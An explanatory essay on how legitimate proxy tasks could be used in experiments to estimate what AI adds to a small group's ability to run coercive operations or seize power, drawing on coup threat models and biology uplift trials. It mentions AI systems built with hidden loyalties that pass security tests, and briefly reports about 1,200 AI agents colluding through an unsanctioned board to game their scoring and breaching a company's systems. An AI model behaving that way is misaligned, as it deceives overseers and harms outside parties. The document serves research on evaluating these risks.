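# Legitimate tasks as proxies for coercive and clandestine operations in AI uplift experiments

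## Why these experiments need a proxy task

An uplift experiment measures how much more people can accomplish with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers have run such experiments in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and the study of ordinary work. A newer, political question is whether five people with AI could run a coercive or clandestine operation that used to need hundreds. Such an operation is a crime, so nobody can run it as an experiment. Researchers have to use a legitimate task instead, and the experiment's value depends on how much that task has in common with the operation.

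### The fear behind the question

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to produce wealth, and this spreads power through a society. Advanced AI could end that dependence. Leaders of an institution could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could build systems with hidden loyalties, which would pass security tests and later act for that person. Or a few executives and officials could keep for themselves systems that outperform human experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

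The argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and Forethought expects the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. An experiment gives today's systems to recruited participants. A small effect would therefore be weak evidence against the fear, and a large one would be an early sign at best, since the participants have no office, staff or privileged access. Forethought also concedes that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could hold it in check. Whether five people could gain power thus depends only partly on what AI adds to their abilities in isolation.

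Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, calls one part of the problem "coalition substitution". People who wanted centralized power have historically needed employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers to cooperate. If AI systems fill most of those posts, Longview argues, society loses much of the protection that comes from individuals being able to object.

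### Work and consent

Large projects depend on the labor of many people. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody also has to convince all those people that what they are doing is good, or at least acceptable, because they can withdraw their consent.

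In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how this constrains a power-seeker. A leader dismantling the checks on his own office needs many helpers, so he can seldom be brazen about it and has to find justifications that supporters will rally behind. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after dissatisfaction spread through society. The soldiers had taken the state, but the country could not function well without everybody else. Forethought points out that government employees can also use their discretion in how they carry out an order, refuse it, or report it. The people who do the work also know about it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI that companies deploy internally, notes that corporate abuse has typically needed human intermediaries and left paper trails.

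Labour substitution is AI doing work that people would have done. Coalition substitution is AI replacing people whose cooperation an operation needed and who could have refused it. The same system can do both. If AI takes over an interior ministry's files, it saves as many hours whether the files are parking permits or lists of opposition members. But clerks might have refused to handle the lists, so replacing them there also removes a check, which the hours saved don't measure.

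Legitimate tasks can't test coalition substitution because the participants have no reason to refuse. An experiment that replaces most of the volunteers sorting relief supplies with AI, for example, demonstrates only labour substitution. Evidence on who refuses orders has to come from elsewhere. An experimenter also can't work out how much consent an operation needs from the size of the institution it targets. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, and in those cases the people who stood aside mattered as much as the people who took part.

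### Measuring uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory uses of the word "uplift". RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to what bad actors could do, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next. The broad sense is the useful one for comparing a harmless task with a harmful one. In this sense, uplift is the change in what people can accomplish with an AI system compared with the tools they would otherwise use, which may be zero or negative.

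The target operation is the coercive or clandestine operation that the experimenter wants to learn about but nobody can run. The proxy task is the legitimate task that participants carry out instead. The usual reason for the substitution is that testing people directly on harmful tasks raises ethical and security problems (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). A realistic rehearsal of a whole operation would also leave a tested plan behind. A legitimate task could stand in for the operation because some of the work is the same. In explaining why AI companies would struggle to spot misuse, Forethought points out that some of what coup plotters might ask of an AI system is continuous with legal activity such as lobbying. However, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task, and they propose a way to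 score how close the two tasks are.

For the experiment itself they recommend at least three conditions:

- People, or teams of people, do the task without the AI system but with web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have. They are the control group.
- The AI system does the task by itself.
- People and the AI system do the task together.

The gap between the first condition and the third is the uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. This matters for organizations because, in a group of five people with AI, the people could in practice contribute very little. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, and ended up breaching the systems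 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

In an invented example, a team of five correctly answers 40 requests for help in a day without AI and 200 with it, so U = 200/40 = 5. If the AI system answers 160 by itself, the team with AI does only 1.25 times as well as the AI alone, and most of the fivefold gain comes from the AI.

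But U compares teams of equal size, and the experimenter's question is about size, so the experiment also needs larger unaided teams. Suppose it takes thirty people without AI to answer 200 requests in the same day, because a bigger team loses time to coordination. Five people with AI then do the work of thirty, so the labour-saving factor (the person-hours a job needs without AI divided by the person-hours it needs with AI) is 6. It would have to be 60 for five people to do the work of three hundred.

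The larger teams also help when the unaided team of five achieves nothing, which makes the denominator zero and U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that AI has made someone capable of a harmful task they couldn't do before. That is sensible for a novice in a laboratory, but for an organization it would produce too many false alarms. Five unaided people will score zero on almost any task that truly needs hundreds, so any progress they make with AI, however small, would count as infinite uplift. Comparing the five who have AI with unaided teams of twenty, fifty or a hundred would at least show roughly how large a team they can match.

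These experiments require many participants and close supervision. When participants work together and influence one another, researchers have to assign whole teams to the conditions at random, so a team of thirty yields one observation. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety (their example is a fivefold uplift), because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers also have to monitor the control group for unsanctioned AI use, which *Principles and Guidelines* lists among the threats to such trials. If control participants secretly consult an AI system on their phones, the measured uplift will usually be too small.

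### What other tests leave out

Most tests of AI systems use no teams or control groups. The standard test is a benchmark, in which researchers score a model's answers to a fixed set of problems. AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, has pointed out that in scientific work, short questions with a single correct answer measure a system's knowledge, which alone does not make it a helpful assistant. AISI calls human uplift studies the gold standard, though it admits that they take a lot of time and money. Benchmarks are even less adequate for measuring help with an operation than help with laboratory work. A model could answer every exam question on logistics without showing whether five people could use it to supply a town.

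Giving one person a realistic piece of work is an improvement, but it still leaves out most of what makes an organization hard to run. Barres and colleagues separate technical difficulty, which remains when a worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act, from organizational difficulty, which comes from having to get those things from other people. In their example, a personnel officer must settle employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the officer has a deadline and must gather the facts from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential.

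They then examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 of them, or 23 per cent, claim to include any such organizational condition. The share that reports a separate result for one cannot be higher. Benchmarks that include authority mostly present it as a written policy, and almost none include work with colleagues. Yet hundreds of people working together create these parts of the job for one another, and an experimenter has to know whether AI can handle them or whether a group of five simply has fewer of them to handle. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because a small team with AI might do well by avoiding the meetings, handovers and approvals of a large one, even if its AI is poor at handling any of them.

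Multiplying one person's gain by the number of staff to estimate an organization's gain would also be a mistake. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors in that field mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their expertise and by what they can physically carry out, whereas organized groups can pool skills and equipment and so turn information into operational capacity. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, which for a study of organizations would mean at least reporting it by team size.

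Some researchers have moved to long, messy trials in real settings. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* cites the example of a small office shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude, Anthropic's AI system, run. Running a shop is much closer to running an operation than answering questions is. But a trial like this covers only the AI-alone condition, so it can't measure uplift unless a human team does the same job without AI.

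### Four candidates

Four kinds of legitimate activity seem plausible as proxies. An election campaign has to plan, persuade voters, and direct many staff and volunteers while facing an opponent and a fixed deadline. Disaster-relief logistics involves moving goods and people into places where roads and communications may have failed. Corporate operations cover a large organization's routine work, such as record-keeping, purchasing, approvals and supervision. An open-source investigation team uses public material, such as photographs, satellite images and company registers, to work out who did what and where.

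Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses any of these, or any other legitimate task, to estimate what AI would add to an illegitimate seizure of power, though this is hard to establish and unpublished work may exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, all about hacking or about biological, chemical and similar weapons, and they describe only one as using teams. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the use of AI in coups an underexplored research area. Longview's call named twelve priority areas and did not mention such an experiment, although a proposal for one might have fitted under "foundational research". The call also excluded proposals aimed at influencing elections, which would probably have ruled out a trial inside a live campaign. For now, evidence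 on all four proxies has to come from experiments run for other purposes.

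## How a result is carried from the proxy to the target

Researchers can learn something about a target operation from an experiment run for another purpose, but they need an argument for why its result should apply there. They can't apply the result directly when the two jobs consist of different work. For example, if five people with AI ran a relief depot that normally takes thirty, it wouldn't follow that five people with AI could do the work of thirty in a coercive operation. AI may help a great deal with the depot's paperwork and not at all with lifting crates, so an operation with less paperwork and more lifting would gain much less.

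A better approach is to carry over separate results for separate kinds of work:

1. Split the target operation into functions, such as planning, persuasion, record-keeping and physical presence, and estimate what share of the person-hours each one takes without AI.
2. Find the same functions in a legitimate task.
3. Measure how many person-hours each function needs in that task, with AI and without it.
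4. Recombine the results using the target's mix of functions, which will usually differ from the proxy's.

### Recombining by the target's own mix

Suppose the target needs H person-hours without AI, and function i takes a share $s_i$ of them. If the labour-saving factor for that function is $m_i$, the function needs $s_i H / m_i$ hours with AI. Adding up the functions gives the new total, and dividing H by this total gives the labour-saving factor for the whole operation:

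$$R = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i / m_i}$$

In an invented example, AI speeds up desk work by a factor of 10 and coordination by a factor of 3, but saves no time on physical presence (a factor of 1). The results for three operations with different mixes of these activities are as follows.

| Desk work / coordination / physical presence (% of hours) | Hours left, as a share of the original | R |
|---|---|---|
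| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.060 + 0.133 + 0 = 0.193 | 5.2 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.050 + 0.100 + 0.200 = 0.350 | 2.9 |
| 15 / 25 / 60 | 0.015 + 0.083 + 0.600 = 0.698 | 1.4 |

The AI system's ability at each function is the same in all three rows, yet R falls from 5.2 to 1.4. An experimenter who used an office task with the top row's mix as a proxy for an operation with the bottom row's mix, and applied the result without adjustment, would overstate the effect more than threefold.

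Averaging the factors, weighted by their shares, overstates R. For the middle row it gives 6.1, more than twice the correct answer. Of every 100 original hours in that row, 35 remain, and 20 of those are physical presence. Even if AI did all the desk work instantly, R would rise only to 3.3. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computer programs, where the time taken by the other parts limits the gain from speeding up one part.

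Work that needs people on the spot limits how much AI can help an operation. If physical presence takes 60 per cent of the hours and AI saves none of them, R can't exceed 1.7, however good the AI is at everything else. For five people to replace three hundred, R would have to be 60. Physical presence could then take up at most one hour in sixty, and AI would have to do all the rest without any human hours. Robots could change this, but an experiment with a chatbot or a software agent can't measure by how much.

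Research on the target's mix of work can matter more than measuring the AI's effect precisely. In the middle row, doubling the desk-work factor from 10 to 20 raises R from 2.9 to 3.1, while moving ten percentage points of the hours from desk work to physical presence lowers R from 2.9 to 2.3. Uplift experiments don't supply the target's mix, so it has to come from historical research on past operations. Records of those operations are likely to be poor, since people doing clandestine work have little reason to log their hours. A good estimate would therefore give R for several plausible mixes.

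Person-hours are also an imperfect guide to the number of people. The formula treats twenty hours of one person's time as equal to one hour of twenty people's time. That is often reasonable for writing and record-keeping. But for functions that need many people at once, R overstates what a small group can do, because five people can't be in thirty places at the same time, however many hours AI frees.

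### Three assumptions

The calculation is valid only under three doubtful assumptions: the functions are separable, the factors stay the same from one setting to another, and using AI requires no extra coordination.

Separability means that speeding up one function leaves the hours for the others unchanged. This assumption can fail in either direction. If AI lets an office send ten times as many letters, somebody has to deal with the extra replies. If AI produces a better delivery plan, the drivers' day is shorter, even though AI does none of the physical work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the related point that a team's performance relative to individuals depends on how the components of a task interact as well as on how many there are.

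A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of research papers, similarly objects that the framework of Vaccaro and colleagues treats tasks as fairly discrete units. A model could help with a complex harmful task by breaking it into stages that each look benign. Some of that help would be knowing how the stages fit together, which a study that measured each function separately would miss. The reviewer also notes that laboratory sessions leave out work that takes days or weeks.

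Researchers can at least check separability on the proxy. They could measure the functions one by one, calculate R from the proxy's mix, and then have other teams do the whole task. If the calculation does not match the result for the proxy, they have little reason to trust it for the target.

Stability is harder to check, because it concerns a setting that nobody can observe. Help may affect two tasks differently even if they have the same name. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) studied help from teammates, not from AI. They had 1,231 people work alone or in groups of three or six on short laboratory tasks. There were 20 tasks, each with three levels of complexity. Depending on the task, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60 per cent better than the best of an equal number of people working separately.

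An influential older scheme sorts such tasks into types, such as generating ideas or solving problems that have a correct answer. Hu and colleagues found almost as much variation within those types as across all the tasks. Constructing words and writing advertisements both count as generating, but groups outperformed their best members only at constructing words, probably because anyone can verify a word, whereas people writing an advertisement get caught up in discussing whether it is appealing. If the benefit of teammates varies this much within a type, the benefit of AI may well too, and "planning" or "persuasion" could be too broad a category for a single factor. A narrower category, such as "planning where the team quickly learns whether the plan worked", would be safer.

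Changing what participants do can also change the result, even when the material stays the same. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's explanations of how it judged their fat content. In the proxy task, participants predicted what the AI would decide. In the actual task, run as a separate online study, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The explanations were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized. People doing the proxy task preferred and trusted the pictures more, while those doing the actual task favoured the ingredient lists.

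Buçinca and colleagues had expected a discrepancy because this kind of proxy task forces people to attend to the AI, whereas in ordinary work they decide how much attention to give it. An uplift experiment that instructs participants to use the AI system for everything could have the same defect. The reversal concerned trust and preference, so it does not show that measured uplift would also reverse. But it occurred between two tasks that were much more similar than an election campaign and a coup are.

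The third assumption, that AI adds no coordination of its own, ignores the time people spend checking its output, correcting its mistakes and keeping several AI agents on the same plan. If these new hours amount to a share c of the original total, the formula becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{c + \sum_i s_i / m_i}$$

With c at 10 per cent, the three values of R fall from 5.2 to 3.4, from 2.9 to 2.2 and from 1.4 to 1.3. R falls most where AI looked most useful, because so few of the original hours were left.

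A small team also has fewer people to brief, which could make c negative, so part of the factor of 3 for coordination might be due to the team's size and not to the AI. Comparing unaided teams of several sizes would help separate the two effects. But directing hundreds of AI agents could bring back much of the coordination that a five-person team had avoided, and the comparison would not measure that.

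### Scoring how similar two tasks are

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to compare the proxy and the target as wholes. They describe each task by 18 numbers between 0 and 1, in four groups:

- cognitive demands: complexity, expertise, type of reasoning, time horizon
- knowledge: programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering, materials
- resources: tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials
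- risk: detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy

If $v_p$ and $v_t$ are the lists of numbers for the proxy and the target, and w is a list of weights expressing how much each dimension matters, the similarity score is

$$S(p,t) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^T(\mathbf{v}_p \odot \mathbf{v}_t)}{\|\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{v}_p\|\,\|\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{v}_t\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two tasks' values dimension by dimension and takes the weighted sum. The denominator is the weighted sum for the proxy times the weighted sum for the target. A logistic function, which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1, then gives the chance that the proxy is valid:

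$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S)}}$$

"Valid" here means that uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target have a correlation of at least 0.25.

In the worked example, which comes from biology, the proxy is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. Vaccaro and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78 between the two, which gives a predicted validity of 0.88 under the illustrative values $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$.

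The paper presents the framework as an example whose details experts and experiments still have to settle, so its numbers are not findings. Anyone adopting the framework would still need to repair its faults. Readers cannot reproduce the 0.78 from the paper, because the calculation refers to "biosecurity weights above", which the paper does not print. With equal weights that sum to one, the formula gives about 1.08.

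When the weights sum to one, a score of 1 means that the two sets of values are unrelated, and a lower score means that the proxy tends to be high where the target is low. Comparing the proxy with itself gives about 1.22, so 1 is not the maximum. Putting equal weight on the four risk dimensions and none on the others gives 0.79, close to the published score, although the two tasks are nearly opposites on those dimensions. The score also depends on the overall size of the weights, and the example's score falls to 0.06 if every weight is 1.

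A standard alternative is cosine similarity, which Hu and colleagues mention as a way to compare tasks. A task compared with itself always scores 1, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the result. With equal weights, the biology example scores 0.90, even though the two tasks differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four dimensions that describe risk. They are within 0.2 of each other on the first 14. Detectability, for instance, is 0.9 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target. Detectability might matter more in a clandestine operation than the other 17 dimensions together, but a similarity formula can't be used to determine whether it does.

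The step from similarity to validity also has problems. With the illustrative parameters, a proxy with zero similarity to the target still has a 68 per cent chance of being valid, compared with 91 per cent for a proxy with a similarity of 1. Real data might produce a steeper curve. The definition of validity also needs work, because one proxy and one target yield only two measurements of uplift, which are too few to calculate a correlation. Researchers could calculate one for each pair by testing several AI systems, or several groups of users, on both tasks.

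Vaccaro and colleagues are also inconsistent about the standard a proxy should meet. In the main text, they suggest that proxies should predict performance on similar tasks with an $R^2$ above 0.25. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction explains and is unrelated to the labour-saving factor R.) In the appendix, they ask for a correlation of 0.25. In a simple straight-line fit, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation, so a proxy could meet the appendix standard while explaining only about 6 per cent of the variation. Meeting either standard would be weak evidence about whether five people could replace hundreds. Even a high correlation would not be enough. If three AI systems produced uplifts of 2, 3 and 4 on the proxy and 20, 30 and 40 on the target, the correlation would be perfect, but the proxy would understate the uplift on the target by a factor of ten.

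All of this requires measuring uplift on the target, which researchers can't do for a seizure of power. Vaccaro and colleagues propose beginning with distinct but similar tasks that are safe to run, and extending the method to more dangerous tasks once it predicts uplift on the safe ones well. Researchers could, for example, use results from a mock campaign to predict uplift in a relief exercise. If the prediction were accurate, it would show that results can carry over between legitimate tasks, but researchers would still have to assume that they carry over to an illegitimate one.

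There is some evidence that results on one set of tasks can be used to predict results on others. Hu and colleagues described tasks by 24 features, fitted a statistical model to 15 tasks, and used it to predict the results for five others. The model's typical error in predicting the advantage of groups over their best members was 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model using the older task types, which did no better than guessing the average every time. The most useful feature was whether a task has a demonstrably correct answer. However, the tasks were short, self-contained, and designed for people without special training, and the study concerned the benefit of working in a group. Hu and colleagues caution that extending the approach to work inside organizations will not be trivial.

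The 18 dimensions would need to be replaced for political operations. They include coordination, chemistry, biology and physics, but none covers opposition, physical presence or the number of people involved. The recombination formula seems more useful for now, mainly because its errors are easier to find. A critic can dispute the share of hours spent on physical presence or the factor for persuasion, and anyone can recalculate R. A reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.78 which part of the target the proxy lacks, or whether the estimate is too high or too low as a result. Task features would still help in deciding whether a particular factor is likely to carry over.

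### Construct and external validity

A well-run experiment can still mislead if it lacks construct validity or external validity. It has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and external validity if its result holds for people, settings and tasks other than those studied. For example, a trial that counts messages sent and calls the total "persuasion" lacks construct validity. If a trial measures changes of opinion properly, but only among people who have volunteered to talk to a campaigner, its result may not hold for a population that distrusts whoever is speaking.

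*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two ways AI can weaken construct validity. The outcome measure may cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, or AI may raise scores by producing fluent, lengthy text that adds no substance. Random assignment solves neither problem, because it can establish that AI caused a difference in scores but not that the scores measure what they are meant to.

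The guidelines also include a template for claims, which covers the participants, the task, the AI system, the estimated effect, the comparison and the period, with a note that anything beyond this scope needs further evidence. For a proxy experiment, such a claim might be that access to a particular AI system halved the person-hours per delivery for teams of five students running a simulated relief depot over two days, compared with teams that had web search. This claim does not cover coercive operations. The recombination formula is meant to provide the further evidence, and readers should be able to tell which part came from the experiment and which from the formula.

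People who run uplift studies know these difficulties well. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, held in July and August 2025. Seven of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed dealt at least partly with misuse by an attacker. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The interviews record experience and opinion, mostly from the United States and with only one person from an AI company, so we can't use them to estimate how often each problem distorts a result.

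Several practitioners worried that their tasks were unrealistic. One, working on a cybersecurity study, doubted that its laboratory environments represented the real world well enough and asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" This is a serious objection to a study that offers one overall result as a forecast, but it may be too harsh for a study that measures functions separately. For example, researchers can measure time spent on stock records in a simulated depot even if the simulation is unrealistic about danger.

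Another practitioner pointed out that researchers have to restrict how participants can reach a goal, or the study becomes unmanageable. Finding no uplift with the methods they allow does not rule out uplift with other methods. This is a severe limitation for studying seizures of power, because a small group with AI might use a method that no large organization ever needed. That method would involve a different mix of functions from the historical one, so the shares in the recombination formula would be wrong.

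Researchers also can't recruit the malicious or highly capable people they are concerned about, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints are different. Cost can force similar substitutions even in harmless research. A practitioner who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Paying for good results can make participants try harder, but Paskov and colleagues note that it may also tempt the control group to use AI secretly. One practitioner expected AI to give a complete novice little uplift, though the same person might succeed at the task after six months of learning to use the tools. A labour-saving factor measured on beginners could therefore be too low for a determined group with time to practise.

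The practitioners suggested that, before the experiment begins, researchers ask subject experts, decision-makers and other study designers how good they think a proxy is, and record what each possible result would imply about the real world. This makes it harder to dismiss an alarming result afterwards as an artefact of the task, or to decide afterwards that a reassuring one is more relevant than previously thought. Several practitioners also favoured measuring performance on sub-tasks, which provides the inputs for the recombination formula. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs whose results agree, since a design choice that strengthens one kind of validity often weakens another.

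### Judging a proxy

These difficulties suggest eight criteria for comparing legitimate tasks. They should not be added up into a score, because they are not equally important. A task with no measurable outcome is useless for an experiment, but if a task lacks one of the target's functions, another proxy can cover it. Some of the criteria also conflict, because the more closely a task reproduces the target's secrecy and the opposition it faces, the more harm the test may do.

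| Criterion | What to ask about the task | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of functions | Which of the target's functions does it contain, and how many hours does each take? | It can't supply a labour-saving factor for a function it lacks. |
| Need for coordination | Do participants depend on one another for information, decisions and handovers? | People working separately on small pieces reveal little about running an organization. |
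| Measurable outcome | Can independent judges score the result within the time of the study? | Otherwise researchers end up counting activity, such as messages or pages. |
| Large-organization comparison | Do large organizations already do this work without the AI system, and do they keep usable records? | Recruiting hundreds of people as a control group is rarely affordable. |
| Opposition | Is anyone trying to make the team fail, and can that opponent adapt? | A method that works against a passive environment may fail against people who respond to it. |
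| Secrecy | Does the team have to conceal what it is doing? | Concealment restricts whom a team can ask, what tools it can use and how openly it can coordinate. |
| Willingness of participants | Do the participants approve of the goal, and would they have any reason to refuse? | Willing volunteers provide no evidence about cooperation that the target might fail to get. |
| Harm done by the test | Could the experiment hurt outsiders, or leave behind a method that others could misuse? | The answer limits how realistic the task can be and how much researchers can publish. |

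## What biology and weapons studies show about the choice of proxy

Researchers have used harmless stand-ins for forbidden tasks most often in biology, because AI companies and governments regard help with biological weapons as one of the most important emerging risks. Two trials published in 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with skills that someone would need to make a dangerous virus. AI helped participants a great deal in the trial where they worked at a computer, but made little measurable difference in the one where they worked in a laboratory.

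### Eight sets of problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long exercise, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many questions to 13 hours for the longest exercise. Everyone could search the web, and participants with AI could also consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

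Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it, a large effect of roughly 3.4 times. The headline figure is higher, at "4.16 times as accurate" (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), because it is an odds ratio, as the interval's label shows. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

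On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts without it. But the novices had an advantage in time, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had at least an hour and a half. AI models alone often did better than novices using them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, for example, AI alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Many participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers or didn't trust them.

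AI gave no measurable advantage on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise on which participants scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key published paper, and they suspect this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, adding one document to a proxy task can remove most of the uplift. But the evidence for this is weak, because they also accidentally omitted a required part of the instructions.

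### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

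The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no help or slight harm.

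The trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect on the main outcome. When planning its size, the researchers assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

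### What could explain the difference

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| AI models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Largely the same, plus GPT-5 near the end |
| Time allowed | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours for five tasks |
| Outcome | Correct answers and scores on exercises | Completing three laboratory tasks |
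| Result without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |

Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, since both groups of researchers used systems from the same few months. Refusals probably can't either, because nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI in the computer-based trial reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

Part of the gap arises because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. With a starting accuracy of 5 per cent, the interval around 4.16 corresponds to multiplying accuracy by about 2.4 to 5.3. That range slightly overlaps the laboratory trial's interval, which reaches 2.62. Describing the results as a fourfold gain at a computer and no gain in a laboratory therefore overstates the disagreement.

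Task difficulty matters too. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high, which rules out a fourfold rise. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it was about 1.8 for growing cells, so the ceiling doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the trials.

The participants also differed. Half of the laboratory participants had a background in biological subjects, which may have made the internet group stronger. Some participants in the computer-based trial had tested AI models before, whereas the laboratory participants had four hours of training in using them. The tools available to the control groups were also not equally useful. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells,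 but such demonstrations are less useful for answering written questions.

The most important difference may be what participants had to hand in. A novice at a computer can get full marks by copying an AI model's answer, but a novice in the laboratory has to use the answer to produce living cells, and any misunderstanding will show in the result. So the computer-based proxy leaves out much of the work of applying advice. Similarity scores may overlook this, because none of the 18 dimensions proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues mentions manual skill.

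But poor manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because the AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA task. Participants with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were correct no more often than those of participants without it. AI might therefore have given little uplift on this step even in a written test. A better experiment would have the same kind of people do the same step on paper and in the laboratory, with and without AI in each setting. The choice of proxy probably changed the measured uplift, but we can't say by how much because neither trial made this comparison.

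### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure that involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Three people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but its description of the internet-only group accounts for only two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to hide any uplift.

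The pilot is more useful for its advice on choosing a proxy. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first, and the task should be safe even if a novice does it wrong. Next, almost nobody should be able to complete the task without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. The task should also represent something a specific kind of attacker would need to do. It should be split into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before, and its outcomes shouldn't depend on an observer's opinion.

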